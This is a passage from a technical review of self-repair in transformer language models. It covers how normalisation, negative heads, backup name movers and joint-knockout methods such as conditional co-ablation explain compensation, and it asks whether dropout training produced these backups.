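Rushing and Nanda suggested that S usually falls because components tend to write in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. A head that does this makes the stream longer, and an unrelated replacement doesn't restore that length. They measured the ratio for a head in Pythia-160M that shows the effect well, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, where only the scaling factor could have compensated, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively.

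To isolate this source in an ordinary model, a researcher can freeze the outputs of all later components, let only the scaling factor change, and compare the result with a run in which the scaling factor is frozen too. Rushing and Nanda subtracted the contributions of heads and MLP layers and estimated that normalisation accounts for around 30% across many layers.

Because each token's value is capped, as described earlier, the 30% figure might partly mean that normalisation outweighs the head's whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda recommended treating it as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. The paper is also inconsistent about what the 30% is a share of. In the detailed analysis it is a share of the direct effect, but in the discussion normalisation explains up to around 30% of self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits and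 self-repair of 0.3 logits, 30% would be 0.15 logits on the first reading and 0.09 on the second.

This part of self-repair follows from the architecture's arithmetic, so it isn't evidence about whether training favoured robustness. It can still change during training. If the model becomes more confident and the correct token's logit rises from 5 to 10, the same head with the same S/S′ will show about twice as much repair.

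### Opposition already present in the intact model

Negative heads and erasure neurons suppress the answer even without an intervention, and a knockout reduces that suppression. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call self-repair works this way. On their account, a compensating unit has a fixed coupling to the component it compensates for, and this coupling is always active.

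An ordinary knockout can't test this claim, since it compares only two states. A unit that switches on when a signal disappears and one that responds in proportion to the signal could give the same result. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They set what they call the core, the one or two neurons that carry most of the true-or-false verdict, to a series of values on the λ scale introduced earlier. They call λ the dose.

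At each dose they measured what a later unit was contributing. They recorded the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verdicts, gave the later unit the value it takes on the opposite statement at the corresponding dose, and recorded the gap again. The amount by which the gap shrank is the unit's contribution, E. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. The roughly linear response between λ = 1 (the intact value) and λ = −1 (the value from the opposite statement) can then be written as

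E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the core neurons, and γ is the strength of its coupling to them. If γ is negative, the unit's contribution rises as the core signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight. If γ is positive, its contribution falls as the signal weakens, and they call the unit a relay.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B had an own value of −0.393 and a γ of −0.398:

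| State of the core neurons | λ | Contribution of the later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −0.79 |
| No information about the statement | 0 | −0.39 |
| Value from the opposite statement | −1 | 0.00 |

The later neuron opposes the right verdict in both of the top two rows, although comparing only those rows would make it appear to "repair" 0.40 logits.

Of the 68 units that responded in this way, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio has little meaning beyond this selected sample.

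They fitted each line using only the doses 1, 0 and −1, then ran the model at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted the new results with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. This is good evidence against an abrupt switch in the units tested, but weaker evidence for a straight line. The new doses lay between the old ones, and both a curve and simple interpolation between neighbouring points predicted the new results better than the lines did.

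The weights alone give some indication of which couplings are strong. In all four models, later units whose read directions were better aligned with a core neuron's write direction tended to have larger couplings, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the coupling. Still, the correlation suggests that the response depends on the trained network's weights and wasn't created by the intervention.

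The normalisation can't explain these results. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn opposition into support, and many of the units made that switch at strong doses. For the three units the researchers examined in detail, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping in the value from an opposite statement needn't. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't apply to deletions.

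### Do counterweights explain the backup heads?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, using two of the three name movers as the core. The seven heads that followed the linear pattern were all counterweights. L10H7, the copy suppression head, had by far the largest coupling at −0.89. Five of the others were backup name movers, with couplings between −0.13 and −0.02.

The response of L11H10, the second negative head, was not linear at first. It became linear when the researchers also controlled L10H7, and L11H10's coupling nearly quadrupled. This agrees with the earlier finding that L11H10 responds to how much L10H7 has already suppressed.

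Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup reported in this circuit is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. This is convincing for the negative heads, but the word "counterweight" is easy to overinterpret for the backup name movers. A negative γ means that a unit contributes more as the core signal weakens, which can be true even of a unit that supports the answer throughout. One attention unit in Mistral-7B had an own value of 0.302 and a γ of −0.083. It contributed about 0.22 in the intact model and 0.39 at λ = −1, so it never opposed the verdict.

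The backup name movers probably belong in this group, at least taken together. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, their combined direct contribution was already positive before the knockout and roughly tripled after it. The dose results suggest that these heads respond gradually, which fits the finding that name movers reduce their attention to the name. However, a standby head can also respond gradually.

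Apart from its narrow range of tasks, the study's main limit is that its account doesn't cover units that have almost no coupling in the intact model and become active only under a knockout. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such units, and say that finding one would refute their conjecture for that setting.

### Artefacts of unnatural activations

Mean ablation, like zero ablation, can push a component well outside its normal range. In a balanced dataset, the dose from mean ablation is near 0 on average, but it can be extreme on individual prompts because it is relative to the difference between the paired statements.

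Suppose a neuron has the value 3.1 on a true statement and 2.9 on its false partner, while its average over the dataset is 2.5. Let λ measure distance from the midpoint, 3.0, so that the true statement is at 1 and the false one at −1. Replacing the neuron's value on the true statement with the average then gives a dose of λ = −5, five times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation put one name mover outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of IOI prompt pairs, and another on 40%. A backup that appears only on prompts where ablation leaves this range may not reflect anything the model does with normal inputs.

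Resample ablation has a different problem. If the replacement comes from a prompt with the same answer, the dose is near 1 and hardly anything changes, but if the answer is the opposite, the dose is near −1 and the signal reverses. In a balanced set of true and false statements, each knockout is therefore about equally likely to change almost nothing or to make twice the intended change. This may cause some of the noise in self-repair measurements.

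A fixed replacement also gives opposite doses on the two statements of a pair. In the earlier example, where the neuron's values were 4 and 2, zeroing it gives λ = −3 on the true statement, which pushes the model towards the wrong verdict, and λ = 3 on the false statement, which strengthens the signal for the right verdict. A researcher who tests only one kind of statement can therefore mistake an exaggerated signal for a missing one.

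Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was deliberate, but changed their minds after finding that normalisation contributed to it. They warned that many other cases of self-repair might also be uninteresting side effects of the intervention. To reduce this risk, they suggested avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation, or using path patching to change only the connections of interest. If compensation disappears under these controls, it was probably an artefact of the intervention.

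### Why compensation is not evidence of a spare

Backup heads are the only standby components among the mechanisms above. Negative heads and erasure neurons were already active before the knockout and became less active after it, and the normalisation rescaled what was left. All these mechanisms raise the self-repair figure, so a large figure doesn't show that training produced a backup component. Even in the IOI circuit, which certainly has backup heads, 39% of the net downstream response came from two heads that had been suppressing the right answer.

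A claim that a model contains a backup component needs evidence that a particular component can do the missing component's work, does little of it in the intact model, and does more of it after the knockout. The knockout should keep activations within their normal range and hold the normalisation fixed. Even then, the result describes the finished model and doesn't show how the backup formed.

Comparing models from different stages of training can narrow down when compensation appeared. Ahmad and colleagues ran their experiment on the base versions of their four models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The main compensating units responded in these versions too, so the couplings evidently formed during pretraining. Compensation was often stronger in the base versions, relative to what the intervention removed. In Mistral-7B, these units restored 24 to 25% of the lost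 verdict in the base model and 8 to 11% in the instruction-tuned one. Comparing two finished checkpoints can't show when during pretraining the couplings formed, or why.

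## Finding backup components with joint knockouts

Knocking out components one at a time can miss both members of a redundant pair, because either can produce the answer without the other. A joint knockout, which removes several components at once, can expose them, as it did with the backup name movers.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a component and its backup to an OR gate, whose output stays on as long as either input is on. Many automated searches for circuits remove one connection at a time and discard it if the output barely changes. At an OR gate, such a search discards the first path it tests, then keeps the other because nothing is left to replace it. The resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour but contains only one of the two paths. Faster methods that estimate each knockout's effect from gradients miss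 both paths.

The opposite experiment avoids this problem by running the model on a corrupted prompt, where it fails, and restoring one component to the output it had on the original prompt. At an OR gate, restoring either input can bring back the answer, so both show an effect. Restoring one component at a time misses components that work only in combination (an AND gate), but knockouts find them, so Chen and colleagues use both tests. They assign a connection to an OR gate if only restoring reveals it, and to an AND gate if only a knockout does. If the thresholds for the two tests are badly matched, a connection whose effect simply adds to that of the others can be misclassified as part of one of these gates.

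Restoring is less suitable for finding standby heads because it inserts the head's output from the intact model, where a nearly inactive backup wrote very little.

### Interaction effects

Let D(A) be the fall in the logit difference after removing A, and D(A, B) the fall after removing A and B together. The interaction of A and B is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

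Take an invented main head that contributes 2 logits, and a backup that normally contributes nothing but can replace 1.5 of them.

| Removed | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Main head | 0.5 |
| Backup head | 0 |
| Both | 2 |

The single effects add to 0.5, so the interaction is 1.5, which is the amount the backup can restore. Interactions can also be negative. If one head finds a name and another copies it, removing either causes the full 2-logit drop, and so does removing both. The interaction is then 2 − 2 − 2 = −2.

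Larger groups can have interactions that don't show up in any pair. If any one of three heads is enough to produce an answer, removing one or two of them has no effect, so every pair has an interaction of zero. Only removing all three reveals the redundancy. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of a joint knockout is the sum of the single effects plus the interactions of every pair, every triple and so on. Single knockouts therefore aren't enough, in general, to predict the effect of a joint knockout.

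They also showed that the gap between a component's knockout effect and its restoration effect is an interaction between that component and the rest of the model. This gap tends to be small when the original and replacement prompts are very similar. In GPT-2 small, knockout and restoration ranked heads in nearly the same order on the indirect object task when the replacement prompt swapped the two names (a rank correlation of 0.92). With unrelated names the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A replacement prompt that is too similar to the original can therefore hide the interactions needed to find backups.

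### A large interaction does not always mean a backup

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) removed whole groups of heads from the IOI circuit by replacing their outputs with averages. On one prompt template, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.350. If the effects added, removing both groups would have lowered it by 0.813. It actually fell by 1.869, so the interaction was about 1.06.

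The two negative name movers had an even larger interaction with the name movers. Across eight combinations of wording and name order, removing the negative heads alone raised the logit difference by 2.270, and removing the name movers alone lowered it by 0.304. If the effects were additive, removing both would have raised it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136, an interaction of 1.83. This happens because the negative heads have much less to suppress once the name movers are gone, not because they do the name movers' work.

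A researcher can tell the two cases apart by removing the second group after the first. With the name movers already gone, removing the backups lowers the logit difference by 1.869 − 0.463 = 1.406 logits, four times as much as when the name movers are present, so the backups have become more important. Removing the negative heads instead still raises the logit difference, by 0.440, so they still reduce it when present, but less strongly than before.

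Pairwise interactions among these three groups don't fully explain their combined effect either. Erramilli found a three-way interaction of 0.319 logits with mean replacement and 0.601 logits with zero replacement.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the comparison before and after removing the main components into a search method, conditional co-ablation. It has four steps:

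1. Choose the main set, such as the three name movers, and record the model's logits with that set removed.
2. Knock out each remaining head on its own in the intact model, and measure how much the logits change.
3. Knock out each of these heads again with the main set already missing, and measure the change from the logits recorded in step 1.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second, and rank the heads by this growth.

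The subtraction matters because some heads are important whether or not the main set is present. A backup should have little effect in step 2 and a larger one in step 3, whereas an irrelevant head should have little effect in either step.

The method doesn't need to know the right answer, because it measures changes to the logits of all tokens. If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, the size of the change on one prompt is

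E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average of the changes weighted by pᵢ. Changes to likely tokens therefore count more, and adding the same constant to every logit counts for nothing. The researchers average E over prompts. Plain squared distance between logits works almost as well.

GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads besides the three name movers. The search knocks out each candidate twice, once alone and once with all three name movers. One more run removes only the name movers, for a total of 283 evaluations beyond the intact run. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 and could still miss a backup that responds only when several name movers are gone. Removing all three together measures their combined interaction with a candidate but doesn't show which name mover was responsible.

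The score compares only the sizes of effects, so it can miss a change of sign. If removing a head helps the answer by 1 logit before and hurts it by 1 logit afterwards, the head's growth may be close to zero.

### Why measurements of the intact model are not enough

To prove that a backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, Gong and colleagues used a toy model whose output can be written as

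y = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is missing. The backup's activation, b, is 1 unless a researcher removes the backup. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1, but the output doesn't depend on it.

| Removed | Output y |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup b | 1 |
| Irrelevant component n | 1 |
| Main component | 1 |
| Main component and b | 0 |
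| Main component and n | 1 |

When the main component is present, 1 − q is zero, so removing b or changing it slightly has no effect, and b looks just like n. The two differ only in the last two rows.

The proof covers scores computed from one component at a time, so it doesn't rule out finding backups from relations between components. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output correlated with that of the name movers, and found the known backups almost as well as with conditional co-ablation. The ranking used no knockouts but required knowing which heads were the name movers. Real backups are also rarely completely inactive in the intact model.

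### Results on the indirect object task

In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from its intact value of 2.57. Removing them together with the eight known backups lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven separate effects.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
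| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Knocking out a similar number of randomly chosen heads had roughly additive effects. With all eleven heads knocked out, about half of the logit difference remained, so other parts of the model also contribute to the answer.

The test of whether conditional co-ablation could find the known backups used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing scores 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score computed from the intact model and 0.603 for ordinary single knockouts. Measuring the heads only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing the heads before and after the removal. A gradient method that made the same comparison scored 0.938.

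A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still have many errors near the top, because only eight of the 141 candidates were known backups. Ranking heads by subtracting the two effects put four of the known backups in the top eight and about six in the top 20. Dividing the effects put all eight in the top 20, but division becomes unstable when the original effect is close to zero.

The researchers also checked whether any equally damaging knockout would expose the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the answer, overall change to the logits and depth in the network. When these sets replaced the name movers as the main set, the method scored about 0.40, no better than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The final normalisation does not explain the result either, since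 the score rose to 0.983 when the researchers froze the normalisation scale throughout the model.

Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by removing the name movers, which could favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made another list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attended to the right name and could copy it but contributed little to the output. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single knockouts. Two of the five heads, L11H1 and L11H6, were not among the original eight, so the standard list of backups is probably incomplete.

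### One backup head

L10H6 is one of the known backups. In the intact model, it attends to the right name with a weight of 0.29 but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference directly. When the name movers are knocked out, its direct contribution rises to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen comparison head stays near 0.01.

L10H6's contribution tripled, but this replaced only a small part of the 2.52 logits that the name movers had contributed directly. The eight backups together gained 1.11 logits. The remaining 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, went from a combined −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17. So about half of the compensation from attention heads came from outside the known backups, presumably in part from the negative name movers.

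The backups also respond gradually. With every name mover intact, removing a backup caused an average of 0.046 logits of damage. This grew to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers. Scaling down the name movers' outputs instead of deleting them had a similar effect. Ahmad and colleagues also measured gradual responses.

### The freezing test

A head's effect may grow even if the head doesn't help repair the damage. To test the selected heads, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze those heads at their intact outputs, as they had done with the known backups. The further fall in the logit difference measures how much of the repair depends on the frozen heads.

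Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused a further loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and an average of 0.27 for random sets of eight. The selected heads clearly matter for the repair, but the larger loss doesn't make them a better list of backups. Freezing the eight heads chosen by the best intact-model score caused a loss of 1.36 logits, and none of them was a known backup. Freezing a negative head would also cause a loss, because the head would keep suppressing the name at full strength.

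The freezing test therefore needs to be combined with a joint knockout. If a candidate can do the main component's work, removing the candidate should do more damage when the main component is also missing. This is not true of a negative head that only suppresses less when the main component is gone.

### Other mechanisms and models

Backups are known only for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so elsewhere Gong and colleagues had to use indirect tests. Within GPT-2 small, they tried four kinds of main set (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and heads that detect repeated tokens), each on three types of prompt. They compared the ranking from conditional co-ablation with the repair measured by freezing each head. The two agreed more often than not in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was 0.12, which is weak support for using the ranking to predict how much a particular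 head repairs.

They also tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, including versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated text. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as great as with ten random heads, depending on the model.

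However, the advantage over simpler methods mostly disappeared. Averaged over the six model families, removing the heads selected by conditional co-ablation did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads. The figure was 6.86 for the intact-model gradient score, which had done poorly on the IOI backups. In three of the eight models, removing the heads selected by ordinary single knockouts did more damage than removing those selected by conditional co-ablation. These results show that the method finds heads that matter for repeated text, but not that they are backups, because removing heads that were already important would also do a lot of damage.

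### Testing every subset

If a group is small enough, a researcher can test every combination of its members. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with groups of 12 MLP neurons, which have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. The models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, were tested on questions that required two steps of reasoning. One asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar.

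For each question, Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as the name of the film's main character. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Often a few neurons were enough. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer contained four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

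In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Simple addition can explain this without backups. Suppose a model prefers Scar by 2 logits and replacing any one of the 12 neurons reduces that preference by 0.5. Replacing any five neurons then changes the answer, so two separate sets of five can each do it. If the subsets were backups for each other, it would be harder for either knockout to change the answer alone.

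The measurements fit this explanation fairly well. Separate subsets appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the model preferred the right answer by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of 13 where its preference was stronger, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction distinguishable from noise. The joint effect of a larger subset was typically about 80% of the sum of its single effects, whereas backups would make it larger than the sum.

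This doesn't show that the models lack backup neurons, because testing every subset of a chosen group can't reveal backups outside it. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, so a backup that is inactive in the intact model would probably not have been included.

### Choosing what to remove

Conditional co-ablation can't find the main set itself, so the researcher has to supply it. The set doesn't have to be complete, as the method still scored 0.94 on the IOI backups when given only the strongest of the three name movers. Wrong heads lower the score more than missing ones do. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers reduced it to 0.74. Direct effects can help a researcher choose the set, but they miss heads that work mainly through other heads.

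Without a main set, there are quickly too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Erramilli tested a shortcut on an artificial system with 64 components and 2,016 possible pairs. Removing many components at once and fitting a model with few interactions recovered the planted pairs using 64 to 72 measurements. This relied on the system having very few interactions, none involving more than two components.

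Random combinations can also miss backups because they seldom remove the whole main set. Erramilli used partial knockouts of the IOI groups to test how well different models predicted the results. Adding an interaction between name movers and backups reduced the average error only from 0.386 to 0.377 logits, even though these groups interact strongly when both are fully removed. An interaction with the negative heads reduced the error to 0.259.

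### When a large knockout breaks something else

Removing more components makes it more likely that a model fails for reasons unrelated to the suspected redundancy. In another experiment, Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B while it answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them removed a signal the model relied on in general. There was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

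Removing more heads doesn't always do more damage. On the IOI task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with their outputs on prompts about unrelated names, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by about 4.7. The other 118 heads were presumably pushing towards the wrong name once the circuit was gone, so we can't attribute the extra drop to the circuit.

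Gong and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they removed the name movers together with eight other heads. When those eight were the known backups, the model still preferred the right name 71% of the time. This fell to 18% when they instead removed the eight heads picked by the best intact-model score, although none of those was a known backup. The researchers therefore judged each knockout by how closely it matched the knockout of the known backups, not by how much damage it did. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation gave logit differences that were on average 0.99 away from that knockout's, compared with 1.24 for random heads. This is a modest improvement, and it is weaker evidence that the method had isolated the backups than the ROC-AUC is.

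## Testing whether dropout produced the backups

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still picked the right name without its name movers. They suggested that training with dropout had caused this by optimising the model to be robust to parts that don't work. They called this a hypothesis and said that finding the origin of the effect would take more work.

If they were right, finding a backup would be a clue that training had repeatedly disabled the component it replaces.

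### Why dropout could reward backups

At each training step, dropout sets each affected value to zero with probability p. Standard software multiplies the remaining values by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average the same. With p = 0.1, a value of 9 becomes 0 a tenth of the time and 10 otherwise. After training, the model normally runs without dropout.

Transformers that use dropout usually apply it both to attention weights and to the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Dropping an attention weight can act like a knockout. If a name mover puts nearly all its attention on "Mary", zeroing that weight stops it from copying the name. Dropping output values has a milder effect, because a layer in GPT-2 small writes 768 numbers at each position, and losing a random tenth of them leaves most of the signal for "Mary" in place.

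An example with invented numbers shows how dropout could favour a backup. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and dropout removes each head on 10% of training passes. If only the two names matter, the loss at a logit difference of x is ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.127 at x = 2 and 0.693 at x = 0. The table compares three arrangements, ignoring the rescaling of surviving values.

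| Arrangement | Loss without dropout | Average loss with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| One head adding 2 logits | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| Two heads adding 1 logit each | 0.127 | 0.166 |
| One head adding 2 logits, with a backup that can restore 1.5 | 0.127 | 0.139 |

All three do equally well without dropout, so the backup wastes parameters, but with dropout it reduces the average loss by about a quarter.

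Splitting the work between two heads also helps, but it produces no self-repair. Knocking out one head removes exactly the 1 logit it was adding. Dropout could therefore make a model more redundant without giving it any backup heads, so evidence that dropout spreads work across heads is not yet evidence for Wang and colleagues' conjecture.

### Self-repair in models trained without dropout

The best-known counterexample is Chinchilla 7B, in which McGrath and colleagues discovered the Hydra effect. It was trained without any dropout, including the variants that skip whole layers at random, and they wrote that this disproved the conjecture.

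A short comment on an online forum also gives some informal evidence from GPT-Neo, another model trained without dropout. The researcher who wrote it gave the model ten random tokens followed by the same ten again, and found four heads in layer 6 with the attention pattern of induction heads. Removing head 6.1 raised the loss. Removing the other three (6.0, 6.6 and 6.11) lowered the loss while 6.1 was intact but raised it once 6.1 was gone, so losing 6.1 turned them from harmful to useful.

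It seemed to the researcher that compensation still occurs without dropout, but less. This is a tentative reading of one experiment, and GPT-Neo differs from GPT-2 in more than dropout. The four heads also run in parallel in the same layer, so removing 6.1 can't change what the other three write, and they are not standby heads that start writing more after a knockout. The researcher guessed that the model uses their outputs differently when 6.1 is missing, which would have to happen in later layers. The shape of the loss function might also explain part of the reversal, since the same change in a logit affects the loss more on tokens that the model predicts badly.

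*Copy Suppression* reports that heads in the Pythia models also suppress copied words, though more weakly than in GPT-2 small. Pythia's training did not use dropout either, so at least one mechanism behind self-repair can form without it.

The weaker effect could come from the difference in dropout or from a difference in architecture, and this comparison can't separate the two. Unlike Pythia, GPT-2 small uses a single matrix to read tokens in and to score them. Negative heads may partly offset a side effect of this sharing, as mentioned earlier, and the strongest ones that *Copy Suppression* found were all in models that share the matrix.

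The indirect object task, which prompted the conjecture, provides a stronger counterexample. Pythia-410M was trained without dropout, yet in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues described earlier, it fully repaired the loss of some of its name-retrieving heads. Zeroing heads that had contributed 0.5 logits didn't lower the logit difference at all. However, this result combines every kind of self-repair, so it doesn't establish that Pythia-410M has standby heads like those in GPT-2 small.

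Gupta and colleagues also found that repair declined with model size in both Pythia and OPT. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Drop Dropout* that OPT kept the dropout settings of the early transformers. The decline therefore seems to occur with and without dropout.

### What the counterexamples leave open

These results show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still contribute to it. Suppose that models restore 30% of what a knockout removes when trained without dropout, and 60% when trained with it. Every model trained without dropout would then show self-repair, even though dropout would account for half of the repair in GPT-2.

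Wang and colleagues were also explaining the backups in one model, GPT-2 small. The Chinchilla results show that another model can develop compensation without dropout, but they can't show what GPT-2 small would have looked like if trained without dropout. The Chinchilla experiments also removed whole layers on factual prompts, while the backup name movers are single heads that respond to the loss of other heads on IOI sentences. Since so many mechanisms produce self-repair, it would be surprising if a single cause explained both.

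For the same reason, GPT-2's well-documented backups aren't evidence that dropout produced them. Researchers have looked for backup heads much harder in GPT-2 small than in any other model. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data, in whether attention and MLP layers run in sequence or in parallel, and in how they represent tokens. Any of these differences could affect how much a model compensates for a knockout.

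### Layers that correct each other without a knockout

A finding from September 2026 suggests that dropout may have the opposite effect. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, with GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models as the exceptions. They suggested that architecture may explain the exceptions. Phi-3 is based on Llama 2 but adds dropout after its attention and MLP layers, as GPT-2 does.

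This is a tentative remark about two model families, Phi and Llama, and Patrawala and colleagues didn't test it by training models with and without dropout. The families differ in other ways, including their training data. A dropout step in a model's code does nothing if its rate is set to zero, so the step doesn't prove that the model was trained with dropout.

The idea is plausible, though. If one layer writes a signal that the next layer is supposed to cancel, dropout will sometimes remove part of the cancellation and leave some of the signal in place. Training with dropout would then favour layers that write less of these signals.

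The correction between layers happens in ordinary forward passes, on nearly all tokens, when no component has been removed, so it is not itself self-repair. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model's layers and becomes more frequent later in a text, by about one correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of context. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several possible features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. They didn't test this interpretation, but if it is right, the correction has a use unrelated to damage.

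Their analysis of individual directions also suggests that the next layer removes some of what the previous layer wrote and reinforces other parts. They took the fifty directions that contributed most to a layer's output, which accounted for a little over 15% of its variance, and estimated how the next layer would respond to a small change in each. Many directions had a response close to −1, so the next layer would remove nearly all of the change. Others had a response of around 0.5, so the next layer would reinforce the change by about half. Between layers without the correction pattern, most responses were close to zero.

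The correction can still affect a knockout. When Patrawala and colleagues subtracted a layer's whole contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output began to point in the same direction as the missing contribution. This effect resembles self-repair and was strongest in the earlier layers. But they cautioned that such an extreme change creates states the model never encounters in normal use, and that the response might come from an unrelated mechanism.

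If dropout does reduce the correction, it would remove one source of self-repair, because a knockout would have less cancellation to undo. Dropout could then add standby heads while reducing erasure, leaving the total amount of self-repair unchanged.

The pattern was absent from the OLMo 7B checkpoint at 5% of training but visible in the one at 21%. Patrawala and colleagues saw the same progression in OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B.

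So the correction isn't an automatic result of the transformer architecture, and it develops before any instruction tuning. The two checkpoints are about 100,000 steps apart, so we can't tell exactly when it develops. But by the later one, OLMo 7B had trained on about half a trillion tokens. A small experiment on dropout could end long before the correction appears, and so miss any effect dropout has on it.

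### What dropout changes in controlled experiments

Several studies have trained models with different dropout rates, but they did not measure self-repair. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT (an older model that fills in missing words) and versions of Pythia with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each model on its data only once, as is usual for large language models. The models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, judging grammar and answering questions.

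The same study found that one method of editing a model's knowledge by adjusting its weights was more successful on models trained without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggested that dropout might lead a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit could miss some of them.

If this is right, dropout does create redundancy, at least for facts. But the multiple copies are a hypothesis to explain the editing results, and other differences between the models might make one harder to edit. Even if the copies exist, they might all contribute at once, like the two heads that split the work in the table above. Testing whether one copy contributes more when another is missing would require a knockout.

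The evidence from attention heads is mixed. Earlier experiments trained BERT from scratch on a small Wikipedia corpus, using dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, and measured how similar the heads' attention patterns were. One measure of similarity rose steadily with dropout, while another rose up to a rate of 0.2, fell, and then rose again at very high rates. Dropping values in the layers that combine the heads' outputs had a larger effect than dropping attention weights, although dropping attention weights more closely resembles knocking out a head.

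Similar attention patterns aren't a good test for backups, because two heads can attend to the same name while one raises its score and the other lowers it, as name movers and negative name movers do. These BERT models also trained on the same small corpus up to 100 times, so dropout plays a different role than it does when a model sees each text once.

Dropout also doesn't seem to remove a transformer's dependence on a few unusual values. *Dropout and the Outliers* (2026) examines attention, weight and activation values that become disproportionately large during training, and describes them as possible single points of failure. Across the models it tested, dropout reduced these outliers on average but didn't eliminate them, contrary to the common belief that dropout evens out the values in a network. An outlier is not the same as an important head, but the result is a reason not to assume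 that dropout protects a model against the loss of any part.

The clearest evidence that dropout can make models robust comes from layer dropout, which skips entire transformer layers at random during training, usually for some of the texts in a batch and not others. Elhoushi and colleagues ran more than 2,400 training experiments with layer dropout on models of 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. They report that the average dropout rate during training predicts how well a trained model tolerates skipped layers without retraining.

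A model that trains with layers missing gets better at working without them, which supports the general idea behind the conjecture. This is much weaker evidence about GPT-2, whose dropout removed individual values instead of whole layers. Elhoushi and colleagues excluded that kind of dropout from their study and noted that it affects training differently.

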